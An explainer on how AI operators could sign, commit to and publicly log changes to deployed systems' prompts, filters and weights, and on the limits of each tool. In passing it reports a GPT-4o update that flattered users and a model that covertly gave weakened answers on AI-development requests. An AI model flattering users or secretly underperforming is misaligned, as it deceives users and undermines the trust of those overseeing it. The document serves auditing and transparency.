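# Cryptographic attestation of AI system configuration changes

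## Configuration changes and the cryptography used to record them

A hosted AI system runs on the computers of the company that operates it, and users reach it over the internet. The operator can rewrite the instructions that the model reads, loosen a filter or install retrained weights at any time, without changing the interface or product name that users see. Cryptographic attestation of configuration changes lets the operator leave evidence that outsiders can check. The operator files a signed record in a public list as evidence that something changed, of how the operator classified the change, and of the time by which the record existed. The aim is to do this while keeping prompts, user data, weights and the text of internal policies secret.

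People want such records because a published safety evaluation describes the system that was tested, which may not be the system now in use. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed the public documentation and interfaces of nine companies that sell access to their own models. They found none that let an outsider verify that the system being served is the one that was evaluated.

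### What can change under one name

The configuration of a deployed system is everything that shapes its answers. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, note that a public model name leads to a service which puts the configuration together at the time of each request. The parts, with a change to each:

- Weights, the numbers that training produces. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a retrained GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected a subtle one.
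- The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It took the line out four days later, after one test showed a 3% drop, as it explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.
- Safety filters, often smaller models that screen requests and answers. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology filter on its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the effect in the company's own testing: about 85% fewer biology requests diverted to a weaker model.
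- Retrieval sources, the pages or documents that the system looks up before it answers. Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT Search fell from an average of 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). The firm that collected the figures suspects a change in how ChatGPT selects sources but could not rule out a fault in its own data.
- Tools, the functions that the model may call. An operator might, for example, let an assistant send email where before it could only draft it.
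- Sampling and reasoning settings, which govern how the system picks each word and how long it works on a problem. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, then reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints.
- Routing, which decides the model or server that handles a request. In September 2025 OpenAI was testing a system that could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, one message at a time, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT that Willison (2025) reproduced.
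- Serving software and hardware. On 25 August 2025 Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, and a few users who had asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) relates.

These parts can also change in quick succession. When OpenAI saw problems with GPT-4o, it patched the system prompt on a Sunday night and began restoring the old weights on Monday. The name "GPT-4o" therefore referred to at least three configurations within five days.

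Anthropic did disclose some of these changes, announcing the new biology filter and explaining the lower reasoning effort in a dialog inside the product. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" only for a change that materially affects what users see and that the operator does not publicly disclose. By that definition, an operator can change a product without renaming it and still be open about the change. DeepSeek, for example, made ten releases under the identifier "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months and listed all of them in its public release notes.

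Changes whose effects the operator does not know are a harder case. In August 2025 a fault sent 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A load-balancing change on 29 August, which looked routine, raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. If Anthropic had been signing records at the time, it would presumably have labelled the change "routine" in good faith.

Outsiders cannot work out from the answers alone which part has moved. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short proof. A language model assigns each possible next word *w* a probability P(*w*), which it computes from a score. Suppose the operator would prefer some other distribution Q, one that uses only words to which P gives some chance. The serving software can add log(Q(*w*)/P(*w*)) to each word's score before the system draws a word. Adding to a score multiplies the probability,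 so the result is

P(*w*) × exp(log(Q(*w*)/P(*w*))) = Q(*w*).

A different model that produces Q without adjustment would give users exactly the same answers, so an outsider could not tell the two systems apart however many answers they collected. The proof concerns observers who see only outputs. Camargo allows that timing measurements, access to the probabilities or privileged audit access could help distinguish the systems, but ordinary users have little of that.

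### The 3 March change and the people it concerns

In a hypothetical case, an operator replaces the system prompt of its hosted assistant and loosens a safety filter at 14:02 UTC on 3 March, without changing the weights. The operator assigns the change to a class by labeling it "safety-relevant".

The operator wants credit for recording this properly, but it does not want to publish the prompt, which competitors could copy, or the filter's rules, which would help people get around them. It also wants a record for its own use, because some of its people can change the product without the others knowing. In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly followed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that a cofounder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone.

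Users want to know whether the system they rely on has changed, and especially whether it is holding back. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one paragraph of its 319-page system card (the document in which a developer reports on a model's safety) disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about advanced AI development, without any sign to the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers protested within hours and the company agreed to make the restriction visible. A developer can therefore disclose a change without reaching the people it affects. Users' conversations also need to stay private. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict even its own engineers' access to chats, which slowed its search for the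 2025 faults, and a public record of changes should not contain them.

An auditor who tests a system, sometimes before its release, wants to know how long the verdict holds. If the auditor passed the assistant in February, the change on 3 March puts that verdict in doubt. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that an auditor who cannot tell whether anything has changed must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every interaction as one with a possibly uncertified system, and both options are burdensome. Auditors may also see material that the public does not, such as the prompt itself under a confidentiality agreement.

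Regulators usually get involved after the event, so they need a record that the operator cannot alter. Reports that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors led the European Commission and a group of US state attorneys general to act around the turn of 2026. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

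The log keeper runs the public list, or transparency log. It needs to know that a record comes from the operator and has the right form, but it does not need to understand the contents. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard for such logs, allows the operator to encrypt the contents. Outsiders also need a way to check the keeper, because it may have its own mistakes to hide.

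### The tools

A hash function is a public procedure that turns an input of any size into a short output of fixed length, called the digest. With the common function SHA-256, the digest is 256 bits long. The same input always gives the same digest, while changing one comma in the 3 March prompt would flip about half of the bits. The function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest, so a digest can identify exactly one text. Replicate, a company that hosts models, already identifies each deployment this way, and Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link between name and system in their sample. The method becomes unreliable if someone finds a feasible way to produce two inputs with the same digest, known as a collision, as researchers did in 2017 for SHA-1, an older standard. Digests also don't show how significant a change is, so a corrected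 typo can't be distinguished from a deleted safety rule by comparing digests alone.

An operator creates a digital signature from a message and a private key, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message and that nobody has altered it since. This assumes that the private key has not leaked, that the checker has the operator's real public key, and that the mathematical problem underlying the scheme remains hard to solve. A signature does not show that the message is true, so an operator could sign a record that labels a safety-relevant change "routine".

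If the operator wants to fix the new prompt on 3 March and show it to an auditor in June, it can publish a commitment, which prevents it from substituting another version in between. In the simplest form, the operator joins the prompt to a long random value, the salt, and publishes the digest of the result: C = H(salt ‖ prompt), where ‖ means "followed by". In June it hands over the prompt and the salt, a step called the opening, and the auditor recomputes C. The salt prevents guessing. Without it, if the secret were a filter threshold between 0.00 and 0.99, anyone could hash all hundred values and see which one matched. A commitment therefore fixes the text and conceals it, provided that the hash function is secure and the salt is random and stays secret. The operator can still refuse to open the commitment, and the commitment does not show that the system ever used the text.

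A Merkle tree lets a checker confirm that a record is in a log without downloading the whole log, which may hold a million records. The log keeper hashes every record, hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest, the root, remains. Any change to a record changes the root. To show that the 3 March record is in the log, the keeper supplies the 20 or so digests that a checker needs to recompute the path from that record to the root (2 to the power of 20 is about a million). This convinces a checker who trusts the hash function and has the right root. But a dishonest keeper could give the auditor one root and the regulator another, which Birkholz and colleagues call equivocation, so the checkers also need a way to compare their roots.

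The operator's own clock is poor evidence of time because the operator sets it. To get a trusted timestamp, the operator sends a digest of its record to an outside authority, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the record. Anyone who trusts the authority's clock, honesty and key then knows that the record existed no later than that time. A timestamp of 14:05 on 3 March rules out the possibility that the operator made up the record on 4 March. It does not show that the prompt changed at 14:02, because the operator might have changed it in February and recorded the change later.

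An enclave is an area that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, so that even the operator's administrators should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. As software loads, the hardware computes a digest of it, called the measurement, and puts this in a report signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. In the scheme that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, the operator runs the model in an enclave and fixes the weights and settings at start-up, and each answer carries a signature tied to the hardware's report. A new prompt on 3 March would then produce a new report. Unlike a signature or a timestamp alone, this evidence comes from the machine that gives the answers. But the checker has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's resistance to attack and the people who set up the enclave. Ristea and Mavroudis say that the scheme does not protect against an operator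 who controls the whole attestation infrastructure. It also does not cover anything outside the measurement, such as a filter on a separate, ordinary server.

(Hardware engineers call this process "attestation". US guidance on software purchasing uses the same word for a statement that a product meets certain requirements, and Birkholz and colleagues quote both definitions. An attestation bundle, the signed record of one change together with the evidence needed to check it, is a statement in the purchasing sense. It may include a hardware report.)

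A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show a checker that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The operator could prove that the new prompt, to which it has published a commitment, still contains a certain prohibition word for word, while keeping the rest secret. Roughly, the operator turns the statement into a large system of equations in which the secret text supplies the unknowns, then proves that it knows a solution. An operator without a solution has only a negligible chance of passing. The guarantee depends on mathematical problems that researchers believe to be hard and, in some versions, on an honest one-time setup. It also depends on the equations correctly expressing the statement, which is possible for a claim that the prompt contains a given sentence but not for a claim that the prompt is harmless, because nobody has a formula for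 harmlessness.

### Seven claims and four views

"Prove that you recorded the change properly" can mean at least seven things, and an operator may be able to prove some of them but have no evidence for the others.

| Claim | In the 3 March case | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| A change occurred | The prompt and filter differ from those of 2 March | The operator's signed admission; a new enclave measurement |
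| It got a certain label | The operator called it "safety-relevant" | The operator's signature |
| The operator recorded it by a certain time | The record existed by 14:05 | A trusted timestamp, or a receipt (the log's signed proof that it registered the record) |
| The recorded configuration is the one in use | Answers at 15:00 come from the new prompt and filter | An enclave report or a zero-knowledge proof, for the parts it covers |
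| No change is missing | The operator did not also alter the routing on 5 March and keep quiet | No single tool; a log can expose deletions but not omissions |
| The label is right | "Safety-relevant" is the correct class under the operator's own rules | Zero-knowledge proofs for mechanical rules; otherwise human judgement and tests |
| The system is still safe | The looser filter does not let dangerous answers through | Tests, and never completely |

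The tools differ greatly in which of these claims they can support. Signatures and timestamps work well for establishing who stated what, and by when. Two different commitments do not by themselves prove that a prompt changed, because committing to the same text with a fresh salt produces a new commitment. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can connect a record to a running system. None of these tools can detect that the operator never wrote a record.

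Safety is a different sort of claim. Ristea and Mavroudis split any claim that a system has some property into two: that somebody evaluated a configuration and found the property there, and that the system people now access is that configuration. Cryptography can help establish the second, but even a perfect chain of signatures can't correct a bad evaluation.

There are four main views on what evidence outsiders should accept. The first is that the operator's signature in a public log is enough, because an operator that lies there leaves permanent evidence against itself. The second is that the operator's word is weak evidence without a hardware report of what the machine loaded. The third, more demanding view is that the operator should supply zero-knowledge proofs, so that outsiders need to trust neither the operator nor the maker of its chips. The fourth is that outsiders should rely less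 on the operator's records than on independent tests of the system and publication of the prompts and policies themselves.

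## What an operator can sign while keeping the contents secret

Most operators presumably keep an internal log of changes already, but outsiders have reason to want more because the operator can edit that log. Chueayen (2026) notes in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* that when someone questions what an AI system did, the company under question "is frequently also the party that produced the record of the decision". Once the operator has given a signed record to a customer, an auditor or a public log, it can't quietly rewrite that record or plausibly deny having made it.

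Proposals for such formats make limited claims. Chueayen's receipts cover single decisions to allow or block a request, and a valid receipt proves only that the key holder attested to its fields. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signed answers from hosted language models, describes its claim as "deliberately narrow". *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which presents a system that records what AI agents do, uses the phrase "conditional verifiability", meaning that outsiders can detect later tampering if certain parties, including the key holder, are honest. A dishonest key holder can sign a false record, and later checks will not detect it.

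One reason to accept a signed record whose contents stay secret is that the usual alternative is guesswork. Guan cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models and that appeared in 187 research papers. Nearly 46% of the endpoints that the auditors evaluated failed a test of the model's identity, and some services that passed still behaved differently from the official one. Such tests leave researchers with a suspicion, while a signed record gives them a statement by a named company that they can hold against it later. On 3 March the operator has to label the change "routine" or "safety-relevant" before it knows how the change will turn out, and once it has released the record, it can't take that label back in June.

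### The bundle for the 3 March change

Borrowing from formats that others have designed for neighbouring purposes, the operator might fill in a bundle like this:

| Field | Entry for 3 March | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| System identifier | The production service behind the assistant | Ties the record to what users reach, since several configurations may share a model name |
| Sequence number | 118 | Exposes a gap if a numbered record goes missing |
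| Digest of the previous record | Digest of record 117 | Exposes later edits to record 117 |
| Old and new commitments | Eight pairs, one for each component of the configuration | Fixes the contents without showing them |
| Change label | "Safety-relevant" | Puts the operator's classification on file |
| Digest of the classification rules | Digest of the rulebook in force that day | Stops the operator from redefining "routine" afterwards |
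| Claimed time of effect | 14:02 UTC | Gives others a time to compare with what they observed |
| Approvers | Key identifiers of an engineer and a reviewer | Shows whose keys authorised the change |
| Signature | Covers everything above | Ties the operator to the whole record |

The sequence number and the previous record's digest link the records into a chain. If the operator edits record 117, its digest no longer matches the one stored in record 118. Chueayen, who makes such links optional, notes that they help only a party that follows the whole sequence. Because the operator holds the signing key, it could rewrite and re-sign every record from 50 onwards. Only someone who had kept the earlier versions would notice, so the operator needs to file the records in a log that others watch. The chain also can't expose a change that was never given a number, because the sequence would have no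 gap.

The time of effect is only the operator's claim, and Chueayen treats the time in a receipt the same way.

Akka's *Signed evidence*, the documentation for a commercial product that tests AI systems by attacking them, describes a practice similar to recording the rulebook's digest. Every test run has a signed bundle that lists the version of each rule and scoring guide and a digest of the final report. A reader can therefore tell which rules produced a verdict, even after the company has revised them. An operator that keeps its rulebook secret should file a commitment instead of a plain digest, because anyone who obtained a leaked copy could match it against the digest.

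The operator signs a separate pair of old and new commitments for each of the eight components, so it can show a regulator the filter while keeping the other seven secret. A single commitment to the entire configuration would make the bundle shorter, but the operator could not show the filter without the prompt, and a one-word edit to the prompt would look the same as a new set of weights. When a component has not changed, the operator repeats the old commitment as the new one, so everyone can see, for example, that the operator claims to be using the same weights as before. Each old commitment in record 118 must also match the corresponding new one in record 117. Anyone can check this without reading the prompt, and a mismatch means that a record is missing or wrong.

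Someone still has to decide what counts as the "text" of each component. Weights may run to hundreds of gigabytes, so the operator would commit to a digest of them. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) suggests hashing each layer of a large model separately and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree. Retrieval sources are harder to commit to. The operator can commit to its rules for choosing web pages, but the pages themselves may change every minute.

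### Signing and checking the same bytes

A signature covers bytes, and software can turn the same record into bytes in many ways. JSON, the text format that most of these proposals use, lets a program put the fields in any order and write a number as 1 or 1.0. These versions mean the same thing to a human reader, but their digests differ, so the check fails and an auditor could reject a genuine record. Python's standard JSON tool replaces "é" with an escape code by default, while JavaScript's writes the letter. For the setting 0.00001, JavaScript writes 0.00001 and Python writes 1e-05.

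One remedy is a canonical form, which permits only one way to write each piece of data. The internet specification RFC 8785 fixes the order of fields, the spacing, and how numbers and characters are written. Guan uses it throughout AEX. Chueayen sorts fields in a similar way but has a separate rule for numbers, and tells signers to round any number that common tools would write differently.

Canonical forms carry their own risk, because the checker has to interpret a record before knowing whether it is genuine. If a record contains the field "label" twice, once with "routine" and once with "safety-relevant", some programs keep the first value and others the last, so a user and a regulator could read different labels under one signature. Chueayen requires checkers to reject any record with duplicate field names. The developers of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software,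 wanted to avoid the problem altogether. Its old signature format required a canonical form, which Krishna says in *in-toto* "should be avoided for security reasons".

The project turned to the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, or DSSE, which carries the exact bytes that the signer signed. The checker verifies those bytes first and interprets them afterwards. Sigstore's *package dsse* defines the string under the signature as

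PAE(type, payload) = "DSSEv1" + SP + LEN(type) + SP + type + SP + LEN(payload) + SP + payload,

where + joins pieces of text, SP is a space and LEN is a length in bytes. If the 3 March bundle takes up 2,316 bytes, the signed string begins "DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 2316" and the bundle follows. The lengths prevent anyone from moving characters between the type and the payload. The type prevents anyone from passing the bundle off as another kind of document with the same signature.

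Legit Security's *SLSA Provenance Blog Series, Part 1* describes in-toto's three layers: the envelope, a statement that serves as a header, and a "predicate" that holds the claims. For 3 March, the statement would identify the configuration and the predicate would hold the fields in the table. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) uses this structure for claims about how a developer trained and released a model. It ties each set of claims to the digest of a particular file, so nobody can attach the claims to another file.

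An operator probably needs both DSSE and a canonical form. DSSE handles the signature, but the operator also commits separately to structured data such as sampling settings. Without a canonical form, that commitment would fail to open if the operator's software later wrote the same settings with different spacing. Seyedkazemi Ardebili likewise uses DSSE for the seal and RFC 8785 for digests of structured records. Nobody has yet written a second implementation to test whether other software produces the same bytes.

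### Salts and guessing

Each component gets a commitment of the form C = H(salt ‖ text), which should have two properties.

*Hiding* means that someone who sees only C learns nothing useful about the text. Suppose an observer names any two prompts, and the operator commits to one of them, chosen by coin toss. If the commitment is hiding, the observer can't use C to guess which prompt was chosen with noticeably better than even odds.

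*Binding* means that the operator can't feasibly find two different texts that give the same C, even if it chooses the salts. This holds because collisions are hard to find. For SHA-256, a general search takes around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

However, binding can fail if the format does not fix the length of the salt, because the hash function receives the salt and the prompt as one run of bytes with nothing marking where the salt ends. Suppose the operator commits to the prompt "Never discuss dosages with users". The operator could later claim that the salt was six characters longer and included "Never ". The commitment would then open correctly to "discuss dosages with users". A fixed salt length prevents this. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) avoids the problem by hashing a structured list that contains the salt, the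 field's name and its value.

Without a salt, hashing does not protect short fields. The temperature, a sampling setting that controls how random the choice of words is, has 201 possible values if the operator sets it between 0.00 and 2.00 in steps of 0.01. A laptop can hash them all in well under a second. Hashing several settings together barely helps, because adding a second setting with 101 values and a reasoning level with three brings the total to only 201 × 101 × 3 = 60,903 combinations.

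An attacker can't guess a long prompt from scratch, but often has some text to start from. Users sometimes coax a chatbot into repeating its system prompt but can't tell whether the copy is accurate. A plain digest of the prompt would let them check. Anyone who had the 2 March prompt could then find the 3 March edit by hashing possible edits until one matched the new digest. A 200-line prompt allows only 200 deletions of a single line and 19,900 deletions of two, so if the operator removed one safety rule, the attacker could identify it within a second.

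Even a hash of model weights can reveal which model an operator is using. Nobody can guess the weights, but if the operator secretly served a publicly downloadable model, anyone could hash the public file and find the match. Users might welcome this discovery, but the operator would have expected the commitment to prevent it.

Plain digests are nonetheless common in the published proposals. Sharif specifies an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the user's prompt in every signed answer. Tan and colleagues record training settings and the type of chip as hashes without specifying a salt, although the list of plausible chips is short enough to guess from. Chueayen acknowledges the danger and tells operators to treat the digest of a request as possible personal data. That draft's remedy is to hash with a secret key, but third parties can then no longer reproduce the result. If the operator used one key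 for everything, an auditor given the key to check a single record could also use it to test guesses about all the others.

A random 256-bit salt stops an attacker from finding the temperature by guessing. The right temperature produces a match only with the right salt, and there are 2^256 possible salts, or about 10^77. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power couldn't identify the temperature, because each wrong temperature matches C for about one salt on average. A complete search would return roughly 200 false answers indistinguishable from the true one.

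The operator needs a fresh salt for every field and must keep each salt secret. If the prompt and the temperature shared a salt, revealing the temperature to a regulator would also reveal the prompt's salt. AEX lets the user supply a random value for a similar purpose, and Guan recommends this wherever privacy matters. But the service returns the value with its answer, so an observer who captured both the value and the digest could guess the contents as before.

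### Opening one field and keeping the rest closed

Suppose a regulator investigates complaints about medication advice in June and asks to see only the filter. The operator opens the commitment to the filter, and the regulator looks for the matching value in record 118 and checks the signature. If the value matches and the signature is valid, the operator committed to these filter rules in that record, though this doesn't show that the rules were running at the time. The prompt and the other six components stay secret.

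Fett and colleagues designed this method for identity documents, so that a person can use the same signed file to show one organisation their address and another their date of birth. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as a Proposed Standard in November 2025. Prorock, Steele and colleagues are adapting it for compact binary records in *Selective Disclosure CBOR Web Tokens (SD-CWT)* (2026). The log standard by Birkholz and colleagues uses signatures from the same family.

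The operator can divide its configuration into more than eight components. If it commits to each paragraph of the prompt separately, it can open the paragraph on self-harm and withhold the one about a commercial partner. The number of commitments would then reveal the number of paragraphs. Fett and colleagues allow decoy digests, which correspond to no field, to disguise the count.

Selective opening also lets the operator reveal only what looks good. It might disclose a strict filter but not a prompt that tells the model to work around it. The regulator can still see that a commitment to the prompt exists and ask for it, and a refusal would be informative. Anyone can verify an opening, so if the regulator's copy of the filter leaks, the operator can't cast doubt on whether it is genuine, as it might with an ordinary leaked document.

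If an operator loses the salt, it can no longer prove what the text was, even if it still has the text. The signature, the label and the record's place in the chain all survive. An operator with something to hide might benefit from such a loss, so a regulator could require operators to keep salts for a set number of years and treat failure to open a commitment as a breach in itself.

Depositing the salts with a third party guards against loss, but the third party can then guess the values of short fields. Anyone who holds the salt for the temperature can find its value in at most 201 guesses. The operator could encrypt the salts before depositing them, or split each one between two custodians so that neither half is useful alone.

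An operator may have a legitimate reason to destroy a salt. If a prompt contained someone's name and the law requires the operator to delete that name, the operator can't remove the entry from an append-only log, but it can delete the prompt's text and the salt. Nobody can then use the commitment left in the log to confirm the name, even if they guess it correctly.

### What a closed record gives away

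A commitment hides a text's length as well as its words, because a 20-word prompt and a 20,000-word prompt both produce 32 bytes. Encrypted contents, which the log standard also permits, usually reveal the text's approximate length. Even with a commitment, readers of the log can see the surrounding fields and the pattern of records over time.

The most revealing part of a record may be its timing. If a researcher publishes a way around the filter on 1 March and the filter's commitment changes on 3 March, attackers can conclude that the operator took the report seriously. During the GPT-4o episode, a public chain of records would have shown competitors that something had gone wrong while OpenAI was still dealing with it. The frequency of records also shows how quickly a company works and when it stops making changes before a launch.

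If the operator commits to each component separately, anyone reading the records can see which one changed. If it goes back to last month's weights and reuses the same salt, the commitment repeats, and readers can tell that it has abandoned the new weights. Approvers' key identifiers link records to individuals even without names, so an attacker could learn which two people approve filter changes and send them phishing emails to get a change approved. Guan finds similar traces in AEX, where records can show which intermediaries took part and which policy labels they applied, even though the texts remain hidden.

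The operator can hide most of this. It can draw new salts for all eight components in every record, leave out their names, and give each approver a different pseudonym each time. It could also file a record every day, whether or not anything had changed. An auditor with the openings could still follow the history, but the public would learn almost nothing. In particular, users would not learn whether the assistant had changed, which was the first thing they wanted to know.

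The label involves the same trade-off. Labeling a change only as "routine" or "safety-relevant" gives users some information and attackers very little. A label like "Safety-relevant: medication filter loosened" would help a worried parent or a doctor much more, but it would also show attackers where to probe. An operator can publish the broad label and make a separate commitment to the detailed one, opening that commitment to auditors immediately and to everyone else later.

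An operator can also balance secrecy and disclosure by delaying publication. On 3 March the operator could publish only the digest of the finished bundle, then release the bundle after 30 days. The digest needs no salt because the fresh commitments inside the bundle already make the bundle impossible to guess. Or the operator could release a month's records together, so that readers can't match a change to that week's news. In either case, a same-day timestamp on the digest prevents the operator from composing the record afterwards.

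However, thirty days is a long time for a hosted AI system. The GPT-4o episode lasted less than a week, and Anthropic withdrew the 100-word limit in Claude Code after four days. With monthly batches, users would have learned of both changes only after they had ended. It makes more sense to delay publishing the details of a filter change than the fact that a safety-relevant change took place, and there is little reason to delay giving auditors either.

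### How the published formats compare

Four recent proposals come close to what the operator needs, but their authors designed them for other purposes.

| Format | What one signed record covers | How it protects the contents | Trace of the 3 March change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif's lifecycle draft | One stage in a model's life, from training data to a single answer | Plain digests | Possibly none, as the weights stay the same |
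| Chueayen's receipts draft | One decision to allow or block a request | Plain digest of the request; policy names in clear | A request blocked on 2 March and allowed on 4 March |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric | One run of an AI agent | Redaction with a signed record of it; plain digests | A new digest for the prompt, if the operator registers its prompts |
| Guan's AEX | One request and its answer | Digests, with an optional random value from the user | None, unless the operator declares the new prompt |

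Sharif's draft has the widest scope. Five kinds of signed record cover the training data, the weights, any compressed version of the weights, the deployment and each answer, and each record contains the digest of the one before. The deployment record lists the model, its weights, the hardware and the signing key, but has no field for a system prompt or a filter, although Sharif describes the chain as tying every answer to a "deployment configuration". Answers from 2 March and 4 March would carry the same digest of the weights and could point to the same deployment record. The design would reveal a switch to cheaper weights, one of the threats Sharif considers, if the operator recorded it honestly.

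Chueayen's receipts identify the model only by name, and the draft's example, "gpt-4o", has referred to several configurations. The receipts might still reveal the 3 March change by accident. A user who sent the same request before and after it could hold two signed receipts with the same digest and model name but opposite outcomes. Those receipts would be good evidence that something had changed, but they wouldn't show what it was.

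AEX addresses differences between what the user sent and what the model received. If a gateway rewrites a request, it can sign a receipt linking the request's digests before and after the change. The user can then distinguish a declared change from tampering. But the declaration is voluntary, and Guan states that AEX does not prove that no hidden prompt exists. On 3 March the operator could replace its prompt, declare nothing, and keep issuing signatures that pass every check.

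Of the four, only NovaFabric gives prompts their own versions and digests. It can also scan a file for secrets, remove them, and sign a redaction record that lists what it removed and where, without revealing the secrets. An operator could publish a prompt in this form, with passages blacked out. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that the signature proves only that the software reported a removal, not that no secret remains. In testing, a repaired set of rules found all 14 types of planted password or key and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. A person would still have to find any sentence that gives away a weakness in the filter, because such sentences lack the recognisable patterns that passwords have.

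None of the four has any official standing. Sharif's and Chueayen's documents are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and are not standards. Both carry the usual notice that they should be cited only as "work in progress". Drafts expire after at most six months, and the March version of Sharif's expired on 2 October 2026. Guan has tested AEX only on a prototype with simulated services, and no independent party has yet tried NovaFabric's procedure for outside checking.

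### Keys and second signatures

All of this depends on keeping the signing key secure. Someone who steals it can issue records in the operator's name, and a dishonest operator can disown an embarrassing record by claiming that the thief signed it. Careless storage of the key therefore weakens the main argument for signed records, which is that they provide lasting evidence against an operator that lies.

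Sharif proposes three levels of keys. A root key lasts for years and stays inside a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and is built never to release the key. The root key signs model keys, which last for months, and the keys that sign individual answers last for days or weeks. A thief who gets one of the short-lived keys can do only limited damage. Change records are few and important, so the operator should probably sign them with one of the better-protected keys.

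Outsiders also need the right public key. A forger can create a new key pair, sign a false bundle and enclose the matching public key, and the signature will check out. Chueayen therefore requires checkers to get the operator's key through a separate channel and compare it with the one in the record.

A regulator may want to check the 3 March bundle ten years later. In Sharif's scheme, the operator publishes current keys on a web page, removes a retired answer-signing key after a recommended 30 days, and keeps it in its own archive. It removes a stolen key at once, and checkers then reject everything that the key signed. These rules suit answers that people check within minutes, but with change records the regulator would depend on the operator's archive, and one theft would discredit years of honest records. Chueayen's draft leaves key lifetimes to other mechanisms and warns that nothing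 in a receipt can distinguish those signed before a theft from backdated forgeries. A checker can tell them apart using an outside log if it registered the honest records before the theft. A large quantum computer would let an attacker forge old signatures made with either draft's method, whereas hash-based commitments would hold up much better.

If an engineer has to remember to sign, a change like the one that a single xAI employee reportedly made to Grok's prompt would leave no record. The operator can instead build signing into its deployment software, so that no new prompt goes live without a signed bundle. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a third party trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record itself, so that outsiders don't have to trust the developer's account. But developers can't run their own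 code and have to use a few approved procedures. The prototype covers only training, and an operator that patches its filters at short notice might resist handing its deployment to someone else.

A second signature is easier to arrange. The programming library *package dsse*, from secure-systems-lab, lets a checker require a minimum number of valid signatures on one envelope, such as one from the engineer and one from a reviewer. In NovaFabric, one person signs a proposal and another signs an approval that contains the proposal's digest. This design suits change labels better because the reviewer can add a separate statement, such as that they read both prompts and agree with the label "safety-relevant".

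Two signatures prove that two keys were used. As Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out, one person can hold both, so the operator has to show who controls each key. Even if two employees hold the keys, they may share the same reasons to describe a change as routine. A signature from a reviewer on the auditor's side would be more convincing, provided the operator opened the commitments to that reviewer before asking for it.

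## How a public log proves that a record existed by a certain time

An operator can re-sign its whole chain of records, so the first view, that a signature in a public log is enough evidence, depends on outsiders holding something the operator can't rewrite. The operator sends record 118 to the keeper of a public log, who returns a receipt that ties the record to one place in that log.

The method comes from the web, where a site proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certification authority. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a site's certificate to someone who doesn't control the site. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify public logs where anyone can look for such certificates. They want browsers eventually to refuse any unlogged certificate, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue. Seyedkazemi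 Ardebili credits earlier work by Haber and Stornetta for linking records by their hashes, and by Crosby and Wallach for the tree structures that keep the proofs short.

Browsers can reject a website's certificate if it hasn't been logged. Chatbot users receive no configuration record that their software could reject in the same way, so pressure on providers to log has to come from a law, a contract or an auditor.

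### Registering the 3 March record

The IETF's RFC 9943 extends this approach from certificates to signed statements about any product, using an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Birkholz and colleagues take their examples from software supply chains, but a change record fits the same scheme. In their terms, the operator is the *issuer*, the signed bundle is a *signed statement*, and the log keeper runs a *transparency service*.

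On 3 March, registration would go like this:

1. The operator signs the bundle together with a header that names the issuer and the subject, here the production service behind the assistant. If it uses the same subject every time, readers can pick out the assistant's history from a log that serves many companies.
2. The log keeper authenticates the sender, which need not be the operator. If the keeper permits it, an auditor who received the signed bundle privately can register it without the operator's help.
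3. The keeper checks the operator's signature and confirms that the required header fields are present.
4. The keeper applies its *registration policy*, the conditions that a record must meet to enter the log. For AI operators, these might include a label from a fixed list and a sequence number one higher than the last.
5. The keeper adds the record to the log and then returns the receipt.

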